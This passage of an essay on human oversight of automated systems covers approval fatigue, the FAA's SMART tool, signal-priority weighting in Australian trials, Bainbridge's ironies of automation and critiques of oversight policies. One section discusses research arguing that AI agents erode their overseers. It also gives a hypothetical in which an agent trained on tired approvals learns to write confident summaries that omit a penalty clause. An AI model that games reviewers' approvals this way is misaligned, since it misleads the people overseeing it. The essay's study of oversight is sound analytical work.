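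A high d is not enough either, because a useful reviewer must reject wrong decisions far more often than right ones. An engineer who rejected half of all overnight closures at random would catch half of the mistaken ones, nearly as many as the careful engineer in the table. But he would also overturn half of the correct ones, at an average cost of £225,000.

The best reason to keep approval points few is that each new one can lower d at the others. According to Bengio and colleagues, the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a central weakness, because users who see many prompts begin to approve them without looking. Suppose the duty engineer must also clear a stream of trivial alerts, and so catches 40% of mistaken closures instead of 60%. Each review then prevents £6,000 less harm, and the budget for the alerts does not include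 that cost.

Fewer approvals need not mean less attention. Anthropic found in its own measurements, which Bengio and colleagues also cite, that experienced users of its agents approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agents more often. These users had largely moved from approving each action (in the loop) to monitoring the agents and stepping in when needed (on the loop).

#### What the arithmetic leaves out

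The calculation is valid only if L includes losses to people outside the organisation. A wrongful fine costs the driver money and may earn the council some, so a council that counted only its own losses would have no reason to review it. Even with everyone's losses included, the calculation leaves out part of the objection to an unreviewed penalty, because a person accused of something has a claim to a hearing whatever the average error rate.

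The test also applies to one decision at a time, so it can miss small harms that add up. Routing software may send three hundred lorries a day down the same residential street because each saves four minutes. No single diversion is worth a dispatcher's time, but somebody has to review their combined effect on the residents.

Checking a sample helps with this. The EDPS describes reviewers who examine a representative subset of decisions and look more closely where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. Sampling usually happens too late to correct the case being reviewed, and mistakes outside the sample may go unnoticed, but the sample gives managers an estimate of p. If 2% of milk orders are wrong, fifty random orders a day will contain about one mistake, and a run of bad days would show that something has changed.

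### SMART, an adviser to American air traffic managers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is trying out this division of labour on a large scale. Its SMART tool (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), built by the startup Air Space Intelligence, combines about 200 streams of data, such as weather, flight paths and controller staffing, to predict congestion and recommend routes and schedules. The FAA began using it around Washington on 21 September 2026 and extended it on 10 November to the airspace of all 22 US air route traffic control centres. The aim is to cut delays, not to improve safety, according to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*.

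Several people see a recommendation before anyone acts on it. AVweb's *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* reports that specialists in Washington study the output and forward recommendations to the FAA's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The command centre sends them to individual air traffic facilities, where local managers decide whether to use them. Controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. The company's chief executive, Phillip Buckendorf, says in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that "the machine never makes a decision."

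That is true of the formal arrangement, but it doesn't show how much the people decide. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises organisations to treat the system as if it were acting alone. The chain offers three chances to catch a mistake, and if each person independently caught half of the bad recommendations, only one in eight would get through. But each knows that someone else has already passed the recommendation on, so they may look less carefully. The EDPS notes that two reviewers avoid this problem if they judge at the same time, without seeing each other's answers.

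The FAA says that SMART helped to reroute 180 flights between the launch and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight. That is fewer than four flights a day, so reviewer fatigue should not be a problem. Time pressure should not be much of a problem either, since the FAA intends the tool for planning hours, days or even weeks ahead. A manager who wrongly refuses a good route gives up, on average, ten minutes and some fuel. Little is therefore lost by reviewing routes here, and the value of review depends mainly on how many bad routes it stops. The figure of 180 can't be used to work that out, because it counts the flights that staff rerouted and not the recommendations they turned down.

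#### The people in the chain

The evidence on the reviewers' position is thinner and comes largely from critics. The controllers' union said at the launch that it had played no part in the tool's design, testing or implementation, according to WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). In a letter of 9 October published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), members of Congress wrote that frontline safety workers had learned of the launch only days ahead or not at all. Other members have since cited reports that the FAA may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout, according to Ryan's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* (2026). The FAA has answered publicly that people stay in charge. If these allegations are true, staff lacked the information and the freedom to object that effective review requires.

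On 13 October, twenty-three House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to examine SMART and the larger traffic-flow system it belongs to. According to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, they wanted the auditors to examine the FAA's safety risk assessments and staff training, and whether the FAA had set measurable standards for safety, effectiveness and reliability.

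#### The November ground stop

On 13 November, three days after the national expansion, a telecommunications failure led the FAA to halt departures across the country for nearly five hours. CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool* reports an estimate that 1.5 million passengers had flights cancelled. Many people suspected SMART because of the timing.

*Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system* (Ortutay and Funk, 2026) reports that the heads of the Transportation Department and the FAA, along with Air Space Intelligence, denied that SMART played any part in the nationwide ground stop. The FAA said SMART does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. Boston 25 News' *FAA says new SMART system was not cause of nationwide ground stop* reports that the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, blamed a project to replace old copper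 wire, which he said had overloaded the network. Their account is plausible, since a planning tool that only sends advice to people has few ways to bring down a communications network, but it comes from the parties with the most to lose if it is wrong. Lawmakers have asked what backup would keep air traffic control running if SMART failed.

#### Who approved the expansion?

SMART's national expansion is a better example of a point where approval matters than any single reroute, because it changed the limits within which the tool works. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats complained that the FAA had gone national 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period. Bengio and colleagues recommend relaxing oversight only as a system demonstrates its reliability. The FAA kept its approval steps, but it expanded the tool's use before it had the planned evidence. Even if all 180 reroutes had gone perfectly,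 the record would still have been consistent with a failure rate of up to about 1.7%.

MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that the FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, defended the decision at a House hearing on 1 December. He said the FAA had expanded SMART because aviation companies and others wanted to test it on routes outside the Washington area. He said the agency was still validating it with airlines, which could use it to choose better routes for the flight plans they submit. He also said that a safety officer worked on the project and that the tool was separate from the controllers' systems. When Representative Hank Johnson pressed him for the benchmarks that would show SMART was ready to expand, Bedford did not name any. If the FAA had none, the person who approved the expansion had no agreed standard for refusing it.

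## The case that public debate is what goes missing

Having a person approve changes at chosen points preserves review, but it does not guarantee public debate. An engineer who approves a new signal timing normally asks whether it will shorten queues, not whether the city would rather have faster buses and shorter waits for people on foot. Some critics fear that when software responds to traffic second by second, nobody asks the second question. The geographer Rob Kitchin, who co-wrote the study of Dublin's control room, has made this argument about cities, and the philosopher John Danaher has made a related one about government in general.

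### Kitchin's four criticisms

In *The Realtimeness of Smart Cities*, Kitchin (2017) gathers four criticisms from other writers on time and technology. These writers all worry that managing a city from moment to moment leaves too little room for learning from the past or planning ahead.

One criticism is that speed leaves no time for reflection. Managers who must respond at once fall back on routine or bias, or hand the decision to software. Kitchin describes the loss by distinguishing *chronos*, or clock time, from *kairos*, the right moment to act. Dublin's signal software runs on clock time, recalculating the timings every cycle whether or not anything important has changed. The right moment to rethink a junction might be the year a school opens beside it. Road detectors can't register that moment, so someone has to notice it and call a meeting.

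This criticism is weak when applied to a single green light, but it matters where designers have made a system faster than it needs to be. Kitchin points out that every "real-time" system has some delay, and that designers partly choose it when they decide whether to sample conditions every few milliseconds or every five minutes. A deadline of a few seconds may therefore come from the design rather than the problem, and is worth questioning.

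Real-time technology also makes people feel they must always be connected and gives them few chances to switch off. This point is mainly about phones and email. It could apply to a manager who gets restocking alerts at midnight, but it is a weak objection to automatic traffic lights, since Kitchin accepts that automation sometimes removes a task altogether.

The criticism most relevant to public debate is that real-time systems encourage technocratic government, in which experts settle political questions as if each had one best answer. Kitchin's example is a traffic control room that tries to keep vehicles moving instead of getting people out of cars and onto public transport. Such systems also tend to treat each event separately. Software can clear a queue every day without anyone discussing its cause, such as a new housing estate with no bus service. Kitchin argues that this way of governing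 excludes the public from any meaningful role.

Finally, software that responds to current conditions can also determine future ones. Mirjalili makes a similar point when he says that an AI traffic light can become "a quiet urban planner". Suppose software gives more green time to the road with the most cars. Driving becomes a little easier, so a few more people drive. Meanwhile, the bus on the side road gets slower and loses passengers. The detectors then count even more cars on the main road, and the software lengthens its green again. Each change is a reasonable response to the data, but nobody chose to have more driving and fewer bus passengers.

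The first step in this argument has some support. ACS's *AI powered traffic lights to free up congested roads* quotes a Victoria Transport Policy Institute review that compares traffic to a gas that fills the space available. It is less clear how far signal timing alone changes people's habits. Kitchin offers no measurements and calls for the empirical research that would provide them.

### Asynchronous cities

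Kitchin's answer is to protect what he and others call the asynchronous city, where people and systems do not all have to move at the same pace. He draws on Julian Bleecker and Nicolas Nova, who want some layers of urban computing to work slowly, out of step with the rest, and even in unexpected or poetic ways. He admits that nobody has worked out the ethics of this in any detail. He also concedes that city life is still lively, so its slower side needs to be maintained rather than revived.

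The idea of separate speeds is useful for traffic signals, though unexpected behaviour is a poor aim because a surprise could injure someone. A controller could keep adjusting the lights every second while its priorities stay fixed between annual public meetings held to reconsider them. Dublin already had a slower process, in which managers met every two weeks to review the configuration, but it was for staff rather than the public.

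### Danaher on rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do. He does not mean that computers have seized power, and officials may still be in or on the loop. His concern is whether a public body has the right to impose decisions made this way.

The argument turns on legitimacy, the property that gives a public body rightful authority to make people obey. Some philosophers judge legitimacy by results, and others by whether the procedure treats people properly. Danaher thinks both matter. An investigation that mistreats witnesses is wrong even if it finds the truth, and a respectful procedure that plainly leads to bad decisions is not good enough either. His argument then has three steps:

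1. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces people's chances of doing either.
3. Growing reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher adapts this from David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. If only results mattered, it would make sense to give power to the best-informed people, even if nobody else could follow their reasons. Danaher sees the same danger when the best-informed party is a computer program.

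Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each new item on any shelf with space, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers know the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without directions from the software. He thinks public bodies could reach a similar position gradually, by adopting one useful system after another.

This case depends largely on how well people need to understand a system. Coglianese and Lai expect that an agency could usually satisfy a court with a general description of its program. Danaher wants citizens to have more than a general description. If a tax authority uses software to choose whom to audit, he thinks people should be able to examine and challenge the factors it uses, though they need not understand every detail. He sees three obstacles: companies and governments keep their programs secret, even programmers may be unable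 to explain a learned model's output, and programmers build new programs on top of older ones until hardly anyone understands the whole.

Danaher does not conclude that governments should abandon algorithms, which can catch tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss and may reduce officials' bias. But he doubts that human review solves the problem. Review achieves little if the reviewer can't follow the program, and if only experts can follow it, the public depends on the experts. So a system could have well-placed approval points, staffed by people who understand their work, and still fail his test.

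*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) disputes the link between opacity and legitimacy. It argues that opaque government is wrong because it leads officials to violate the public's rights or neglect their duties. An algorithm does not seem to have duties in the same sense, so the case against it needs a different basis. This is a serious problem for Danaher if an algorithm governs alone, but less so when a council runs the software, because the council still owes residents an explanation.

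At a traffic junction, the demand for participation matters more than the demand for understanding. A resident could understand every step of Dublin's saturation formula and still have had no part in deciding that only main roads can trigger a longer signal cycle.

### The same sensor data, opposite green times

An example with invented numbers shows how much can depend on such a decision. A bus carrying 50 people waits on one road, and 20 cars carrying a total of 24 people wait on the other. The software has 50 seconds of green light to divide between the two roads and must give each at least 10. It could divide the time in proportion to vehicles or to people.

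| What the software counts | Bus road | Car road | Green for the bus road | Green for the car road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 1 | 20 | 10 seconds | 40 seconds |
| People | 50 | 24 | 34 seconds | 16 seconds |

Counting vehicles would give the bus road only 2.4 seconds, so the preset minimum raises that to 10 seconds. If one car crosses every two seconds, all 20 cars get through. Counting people gives the bus road the advantage instead, and only eight cars get through.

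An engineer would object that no bus needs 34 seconds to cross a junction. A better program would give each road the time it needs, say 10 seconds for the bus and 40 for the cars, and choose which goes first. If changing the lights takes five seconds, the bus waits 45 seconds when the cars go first, and each car waits an extra 15 seconds when the bus does.

| Extra waiting | Cars go first | Bus goes first |
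|---|---|---|
| Added up over vehicles | 1 × 45 = 45 seconds | 20 × 15 = 300 seconds |
| Added up over people | 50 × 45 = 2,250 seconds | 24 × 15 = 360 seconds |

Better engineering does not remove the conflict. A program that minimises waiting per vehicle lets the cars go first, while one that minimises waiting per person gives priority to the bus. Here, counting vehicles gives a minute of a car occupant's time about 42 times the weight of a minute of a bus passenger's, so it is not a neutral measure.

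The bus goes first if it counts for more than about 6.7 cars. If every person counts equally, it needs only nine people on board to go first. A camera can tell a bus from a car, and ticket records can help estimate how many people are on it, but neither shows how much their time is worth. Counting everyone equally is also a choice, and a council might want to give extra weight to people waiting in the rain or to a bus that is already late. Mirjalili describes a school junction at 8:30 in the morning, where a line of cars, a bus full of children, a cyclist and pupils on foot all want to move.

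### The trial in Moreton Bay

The City of Moreton Bay, a council area north of Brisbane, Australia, will soon face this choice. According to its *Green light for Australia-first pilot of AI-powered traffic signalling* (6 July 2026), the council will install a new controller at the junction of Moreton Parade and Paper Avenue in Petrie. The controller manages each traffic movement separately, without a fixed sequence, instead of grouping movements into phases. The council also plans to shorten the time when every light is red between conflicting movements, while keeping what it considers a safe margin.

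The junction will have four cameras and two LiDAR sensors, which measure distance with laser light, according to iTnews' *City of Moreton Bay to trial object detection and AI for traffic flow*. The existing detectors in the road will stay in use. The new sensors should distinguish cars, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians. ACS puts the cost at around A$170,000 and reports that the supplier, Swarco, says its technology can reduce waiting times by more than 10%.

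The council decided what the trial is for. Its announcement emphasises shorter waits for motorists, and says the system can also give priority to buses and cyclists. The mayor, Peter Flannery, said it could favour "higher traffic flows of vehicles including public transport" as conditions change. If "higher flows" means more vehicles, the 20 cars in the example would get priority over the bus unless someone gave the bus extra weight. The announcement doesn't specify any weights.

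It doesn't mention asking the public either. A council spokesperson told iTnews that staff had spent 18 months studying the technology, building their skills and working closely with industry partners. The council does consult residents about some traffic lights. City of Moreton Bay's *Brays and Henry Roads Griffin intersection review* invited comments on a plan to put ordinary signals at a junction with about 13,000 vehicles a day. Residents could comment on whether to have lights at all, which is a more familiar question than how the lights should rank them.

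The planned evaluation reflects the same priorities, comparing traffic flow, idling and emissions before and after the change, according to McKimm in *Australia’s First AI Traffic Light Trial Launches to Cut Red-Light Wait Times*. It won't measure pedestrians' waiting times, so the trial could succeed by its own measures even if people on foot waited longer. The council had published no results by early December 2026. It plans to run the first site for 12 months, so a full year of data can't be available before late 2027.

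One quiet junction on the way to a university car park does not warrant a long public debate, but the council intends to move on to more complex sites and then write a business case for using the system across the city. The pilot is due to end in early 2029. Priorities that engineers chose for a test could easily become the default across the city. In Kitchin's terms, the right time for debate is before the business case, while the priorities are still easy to change.

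Brisbane will follow with a much larger pilot at 37 junctions in early 2027. Its operators will be able to set priorities among cars, public transport, trucks, cyclists and pedestrians, according to the Russian news agency Prime, which summarised a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC. Having operators set the goals as well as watch the system is better than leaving the goals hidden in the software, but the public may still have no say in the settings. Inside Local Government's *Australian-first AI traffic lights signal new era for Brisbane drivers* lists benefits including travel times up to 15% shorter and queues up to 22% shorter, but none specific to bus passengers or people on foot.

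Similar technology can serve different goals. At Manly Wharf in Sydney, sensors count the people using a crossing so that the green light for pedestrians can last longer when a ferry unloads. NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* reports that the trial cut risk at the crossing by more than 30%. Although that figure comes from the government that ran the trial, the choice of measure suggests that officials set out to help pedestrians and judged the signal by whether it did.

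### Could the debate happen earlier?

Supporters of automation can reply that people don't need to debate at the junction if they have already debated the goals and limits. Mirjalili also recommends that cities decide their public goals before they choose the technology. Dublin's discussion of the amber man worked this way.

People often debate goals too vague to settle anything. City of Moreton Bay's *Community feedback drives investment in safer streets & neighbourhoods* (2026) reports that nearly seven in ten residents consider feeling safe one of the most important things about where they live. The council says that such surveys help to set its priorities. But a controller has to be set to count a bus as five cars or forty, and a general wish for safety doesn't determine which. A useful earlier debate would have to cover the weights themselves and show what each option does. Residents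 could compare a setting that holds the full bus for 45 seconds with one that adds 15 seconds to every car's wait. They would also need a date for reopening the question, since today's timings can change how people travel.

#### Older control rooms

Another reply is that there was little public debate to lose. Kitchin himself writes that the work of control rooms is largely hidden from the public, and these rooms have existed since the mid-twentieth century. In Dublin, people rather than software changed the cycle lengths without a vote.

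This reply is a good answer to the claim that automation ended a lively public debate about traffic signals, since Kitchin gives no evidence that there was one. But it doesn't show that the old arrangement was good enough, and replacing a controller is one of the few times a council has to think about priorities anyway.

People could also influence the older systems by pressuring officials. In Palm Beach County, Florida, residents campaigned for protected left-turn arrows at two junctions where drivers had to judge gaps in oncoming traffic. The county normally required five left-turn crashes within 12 months for an arrow, and neither junction had that many. WPTV's *Community win* reports that the county agreed to install the arrows anyway, less than two weeks after the station first covered the campaign.

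The case shows that public argument can be quick and can override a numerical rule. But if arrows depend on public pressure, a dangerous junction without an energetic campaigner may never get one. A debate about the five-crash threshold would help people at every junction, and is separate from one person's right to challenge one decision.

#### Weights that people can see

The most promising reply is that software can make priorities easier to debate. An engineer may favour main roads for decades out of habit, without ever saying so. If software expresses that priority as a numerical weight, a councillor can propose a different number. At Manly, the SCATS team's slides describe a model with four thresholds that lengthens the green according to how many people are present. A resident who thinks the crossing responds too slowly could ask the agency to lower a threshold, which is more precise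 than asking engineers to care more about pedestrians.

That advantage depends on publication. Moreton Bay declined to discuss its individual industry partnerships, according to McKimm, and Sydney campaigners have complained that the state does not publish its signal timings. With a learned model, publishing the weights may not be enough, because its behaviour can depart from the goal its developers set in training. Residents would also need to see the results, such as average waits for drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians at each junction.

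Choosing weights also can't address Kitchin's broader criticism, because weights only divide the green time among people who have already decided how to travel. It doesn't involve deciding whether the street should have a bus lane or the estate up the road should have a bus. A council could debate the value of a bus passenger's minute and still need a separate debate about its transport plan.

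## The case that a human reviewer is a weak safeguard

Publishing a system's weights lets people argue about its goals, but somebody still has to notice when it goes wrong during operation. Organisations usually give that job to an operator who watches a screen and can take over. Some researchers think this operator is a poor safeguard, and that even someone who was skilled when the software was introduced will get worse at the job.

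The classic statement of this case is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discusses process plants and draws examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including dealing with breakdowns. Better automation breaks down less often, so the operator has less practice when the next breakdown comes. Later researchers compared this to felling trees, where taller trees fall harder. According to *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025), more automation improves routine work but makes people significantly worse at monitoring and at reacting to failure.

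### How an operator loses the ability to take over

When software takes over chemical dosing at a water treatment plant, an operator who did it by hand for years first loses manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly with a few actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Physical skills fade without use, so after enough years of watching the software, the experienced operator may handle the plant like a beginner. Then, when the readings swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged the dose.

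The operator's knowledge of the plant fades too. People most easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace this. She also worried that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have that experience.

A human reviewer may also lack situation awareness, a grasp of what is happening now and what is likely to happen next. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act quickly after an alarm starts with almost none of that awareness.

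The operator might keep up by watching closely, but even highly motivated people can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. The plant therefore needs an alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The software can also hide a fault by correcting for it. If a tank has a slow leak, the controller may keep opening the inlet valve wider, so the level will look normal until the valve is fully open.

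By the time the operator takes over, something unusual has happened, so he needs more skill than on an ordinary day but has less. Bainbridge also objected to asking him to check the software's decisions, which she called an "impossible task". If the plant installed a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, he can't verify each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

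### Evidence that skills fade

Cindy Hendrikse, a former air traffic services officer in Johannesburg with a doctorate in aviation law, describes the same process in an August 2026 article on allAfrica. Controllers are moving from keeping aircraft apart themselves to monitoring systems and stepping in when necessary. Their mental picture of the traffic can weaken, and skills they rarely use may fade. If the system then fails, their workload jumps, and they may lack the experience to control traffic without it.

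Hendrikse surveyed controllers in South Africa and several other countries. Most said their automated systems did not work together and that they used improvised workarounds, which she links to incidents such as aircraft coming too close together. Some training had not prepared them for how the systems worked in practice.

The article also reports that South African general aviation accidents rose 69% in 2021–22 and incidents rose 77%, but neither figure shows that automation caused the increase. The comparison year fell during the pandemic, and The Citizen's *Air traffic control alarm* points to understaffing, tired controllers and unmaintained equipment.

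The survey's evidence on lost skills is also unclear. Hendrikse says in *UCT study highlights aviation legislation gaps that could impact flight safety* (University of Cape Town, 2025) that controllers reported losing manual skills, but the abstract of *The impact of air traffic management automation on the human performance* (Hendrikse, 2025) attributes this to earlier research. According to the abstract, the survey itself found that controllers follow procedures even when these are inaccurate, and that failures greatly increase their workload. The account describes well how the problem could arise, but doesn't measure it.

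People may lose skill at a task once AI starts helping them with it. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, cite a study of colonoscopies at several centres that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Before the AI arrived, doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of procedures. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it. Lost skill may not explain the whole drop, because doctors' effort or the mix of patients may also have changed.

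In a study of 126 airline pilots, recent flying predicted performance on a manual approach better than total experience did. Other research found that pilots who relied on automation kept the physical skills of manual flying better than the mental ones. That is discouraging for control rooms, where most of the work is diagnosis.

#### Why an organisation might let skills go

Managers could let skills decline even if they understood the risk. Gan and Gan model an organisation that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors. As the checker improves, each extra hour of human practice prevents fewer errors on an ordinary day, so the organisation pays for less practice.

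| Automated checker | Errors found while it works | Errors found when it first fails |
|---|---|---|
| Least informative | 86.8% | 75.0% |
| Most informative | 99.3% | 21.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with assumed values, but they show that a weak reserve can be a reasonable choice. Over a long run that includes breakdowns, the organisation with the best checker misses 8.8% of errors, against 15.0% with the worst. It loses skill but misses fewer errors on average, which is a bad trade only if errors during a breakdown do exceptional harm.

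Retraining people after the breakdown comes too late to protect the first decisions. If a team loses 10% of its skill each month and new training takes four months to help, the team must start about 37% above the required level to avoid falling below it before then (1 ÷ 0.9³ ≈ 1.37). *AI Debris* (2026) points out that removing the software doesn't restore the skill either, because experienced staff may have left and taken unwritten knowledge with them.

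This matters less if a loop can stop safely. Dublin's junctions can fall back on stored timings, so nobody has to remember how to run them by hand. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever it was simple and inexpensive. Air traffic control can't stop with aircraft in the sky, so its reserve of skill is worth maintaining.

### Ben Green's case against oversight policies

Governments often rely on a human reviewer anyway. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green uses "oversight" to mean a person's judgment at the moment of a particular decision, so his criticism applies to review, not public debate.

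Green's first objection to policies requiring human oversight is that people can't do what the policies ask. An agency can get around a ban on fully automated decisions by having someone click "approve". Giving that person real discretion often doesn't help, since most of the research Green reviews finds that people follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Training reduces this bias but doesn't eliminate it, and explaining an algorithm's output can make people trust it more even when it is wrong.

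The second objection is that a reviewer makes a bad system look safe. In Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false match by facial recognition software. The police chief blamed sloppy work by the investigators, although he had said that the software was wrong 96% of the time. This made the investigators what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", meaning that they took the blame for the system's failure. Green thinks the chief and the vendors bear more of the responsibility, because they chose and supplied the system. Austria's employment service benefited in a similar way when it praised its algorithm's precision but defended it as a mere "second opinion".

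Green's evidence only partly applies to traffic and logistics. Much of it concerns judges, police and welfare staff, who often have to predict what a person will do or decide whether a match is genuine. A Dublin operator who sees a tram stuck across a junction doesn't have to predict anything. The evidence is more relevant to a manager deciding whether a recommended air route will be better in three hours.

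#### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes that an agency justify a high-stakes system in writing before using it. The agency would have to show that the use is acceptable at all, that the decision doesn't need more individual judgment than an algorithm can provide, and that the algorithm has passed rigorous, open tests. He would let an algorithm decide mostly or entirely alone only if the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. A single green light at a junction fits that description, so here he agrees with supporters of automation.

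An agency that plans to use a reviewer would also need evidence that the reviewer can do the job. Green suggests experiments, first with members of the public and then with practitioners, and monitoring after launch. The public or an elected body would review the agency's written case and could reject it. One of his models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

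For SMART, the FAA's route-planning tool, this would have meant testing managers on past days of traffic with some bad recommendations mixed in, then publishing how many they rejected. In Moreton Bay, the council would have had to publish its case for the new signal controller before installing it, and residents could have asked how much weight it would give a bus.

A test before launch may overstate how well staff will perform five years later, because it measures people who still do the work by hand, and Bainbridge argues that skills deteriorate when they aren't used. Green wants agencies to keep recording how often staff override the system, but a count of overrides doesn't include the errors that staff missed.

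Gan and Gan propose filling this gap with repeated tests on new cases that have known answers, including planted errors. Staff would work through the cases with and without the software. Testers would count false alarms as well as misses, because a reviewer who rejected everything would miss no errors. Even a test with 100 faulty cases and 100 sound ones would give only a rough estimate of a team's performance. It could show that the team falls far short of a demanding standard, but not that it has got slightly worse since the last test.

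### When the software also adapts to the reviewer

AI agents may make the problem worse. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans and actions faster than its user can read them, and the user wants the job finished and is prone to approval fatigue. Because the agent does the work, the user gets less practice at the skills needed to judge that work.

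Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of the agent, which did not happen in Bainbridge's plants. Suppose a retailer's tired buyers quickly approve any change of supplier that comes with a short, confident summary. If the developer counts those approvals as successes, training will favour such summaries, including ones that omit a penalty clause in the old contract. The buyers would then find it even easier to approve a bad change.

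The risk is plausible, but the paper offers no direct evidence that it has happened. It reviews other people's research, much of it on chatbots and coding tools, and some of the findings are preliminary or rely on users' own reports. Anthropic also found that experienced users interrupted its agents more often, which suggests that some people learn to supervise differently rather than stop paying attention.

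Mitchell and colleagues doubt that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and agents are improving quickly. These differences may make adaptation harder, but they don't show that it will fail.

#### Their remedies, applied to a control room

They propose a long list of remedies and recommend using several together. In a traffic control room, some of the main ones might look like this:

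| Remedy | Example | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate friction | An operator writes down which road to favour before seeing the software's recommendation | Decisions take longer, and users may dislike it |
| Rotation and breaks | Staff alternate between supervising the software and timing junctions themselves | Each person needs time to catch up with current conditions |
| Preserved practice | Every operator regularly plans signal timings without help | Practice takes time away from other work |
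| Training | Staff study the software's typical errors and learn to recognise when their own attention is slipping | Automation bias persists |
| Planted errors | A supervisor adds a known bad recommendation to the queue | Staff may resent the surveillance or stop trusting the software |
| Separate roles | The person who approves a timing change has no target for vehicle speeds | The room needs more staff |

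Rotating operators to keep them alert conflicts with situation awareness. If an operator can stay attentive to a quiet screen for about half an hour, but first needs 15 to 30 minutes to form a picture of the traffic, each half-hour watch takes 45 to 60 minutes. A single desk would need one and a half to two people at all times. Few councils would pay for that, and it would be better to have an alarm monitor the quiet periods.

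Bainbridge also warned against adding artificial computer failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting the computer. Planted errors are therefore safer in a separate exercise than among live recommendations, where an error the reviewer missed might also take effect unless someone had blocked it.

Requiring people to keep practicing has the best precedent. American rules require a licensed reactor operator to work at least seven eight-hour or five twelve-hour shifts every quarter. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision before returning to normal duty, and every operator takes an annual operating test. An airline pilot must have made three take-offs and landings in the same type of aircraft in the previous 90 days.

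Encouraging people to practise manual control is weaker than scheduling the practice. In 2013 the FAA urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, but three years later government auditors found that the agency lacked a good way to know how often pilots did so. Bainbridge suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impractical.

### What better design can fix

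The evidence against human review is strongest when the reviewer's job is to watch a quiet screen for rare faults. Even motivated people can't sustain the attention this requires. The evidence against review is much weaker when someone with time and good information decides a particular case. Bainbridge herself concluded that people "can be impressive problem solvers" when they are not under time pressure.

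Her "impossible task" is a serious objection to checking every decision, but it doesn't rule out checking a few. Suppose software is wrong in 2% of cases, a reviewer who works independently is wrong in 10%, and the reviewer's answer always replaces the software's. In 1,000 decisions, the reviewer corrects 18 of the software's 20 mistakes but overturns 98 correct decisions, which raises the error rate from 2% to 10%. Review is still worthwhile, before counting its own cost, if letting through a wrong decision does more than about 5.4 times as much harm as blocking a right one.

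A reviewer may also have information that the software lacks. The Dublin taxi driver could report the moved barriers because he had seen the road, though he was no better than SCATS at calculating green times.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) build on this point to defend human review in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, which sets out the four conditions for effective review that the EDPS later adopted. They concede that the research is mixed, but cite cases in which operators did catch a machine's errors. On their account, a failure of review often shows which condition was missing. For example, if supervising a fleet of driverless vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the job is badly designed.

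In one promising design, the software lists several possible answers, calibrated so that the right answer is on the list at a chosen rate, such as 95% of the time. If the list has only one answer, the software acts. Otherwise a person chooses from the list, and for certain tasks this has made joint decisions more accurate. The person gets a manageable number of real choices, though most will be hard. The calibration also relies on new cases resembling those used to set it, so a flood or a street festival could make it inaccurate.

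The strongest reply is that critics have focused on only one kind of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes at least three layers. Someone may correct individual outputs in real time, others may study the system's results over weeks and redesign it, and compliance staff may enforce legal requirements. Oversight should be judged by whether these layers together make harm less likely or less severe. In Dublin, the engineers' junction surveys and the managers' fortnightly reviews would still be useful even if the operator on duty at two in the morning was tired.

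This reply answers much of Bainbridge's argument about situation awareness, since people who work over weeks have time to find out what is happening. It is a weaker answer to the argument about skill, because an engineer who has never planned signal timings may struggle to recognise a bad plan, however long she studies it.

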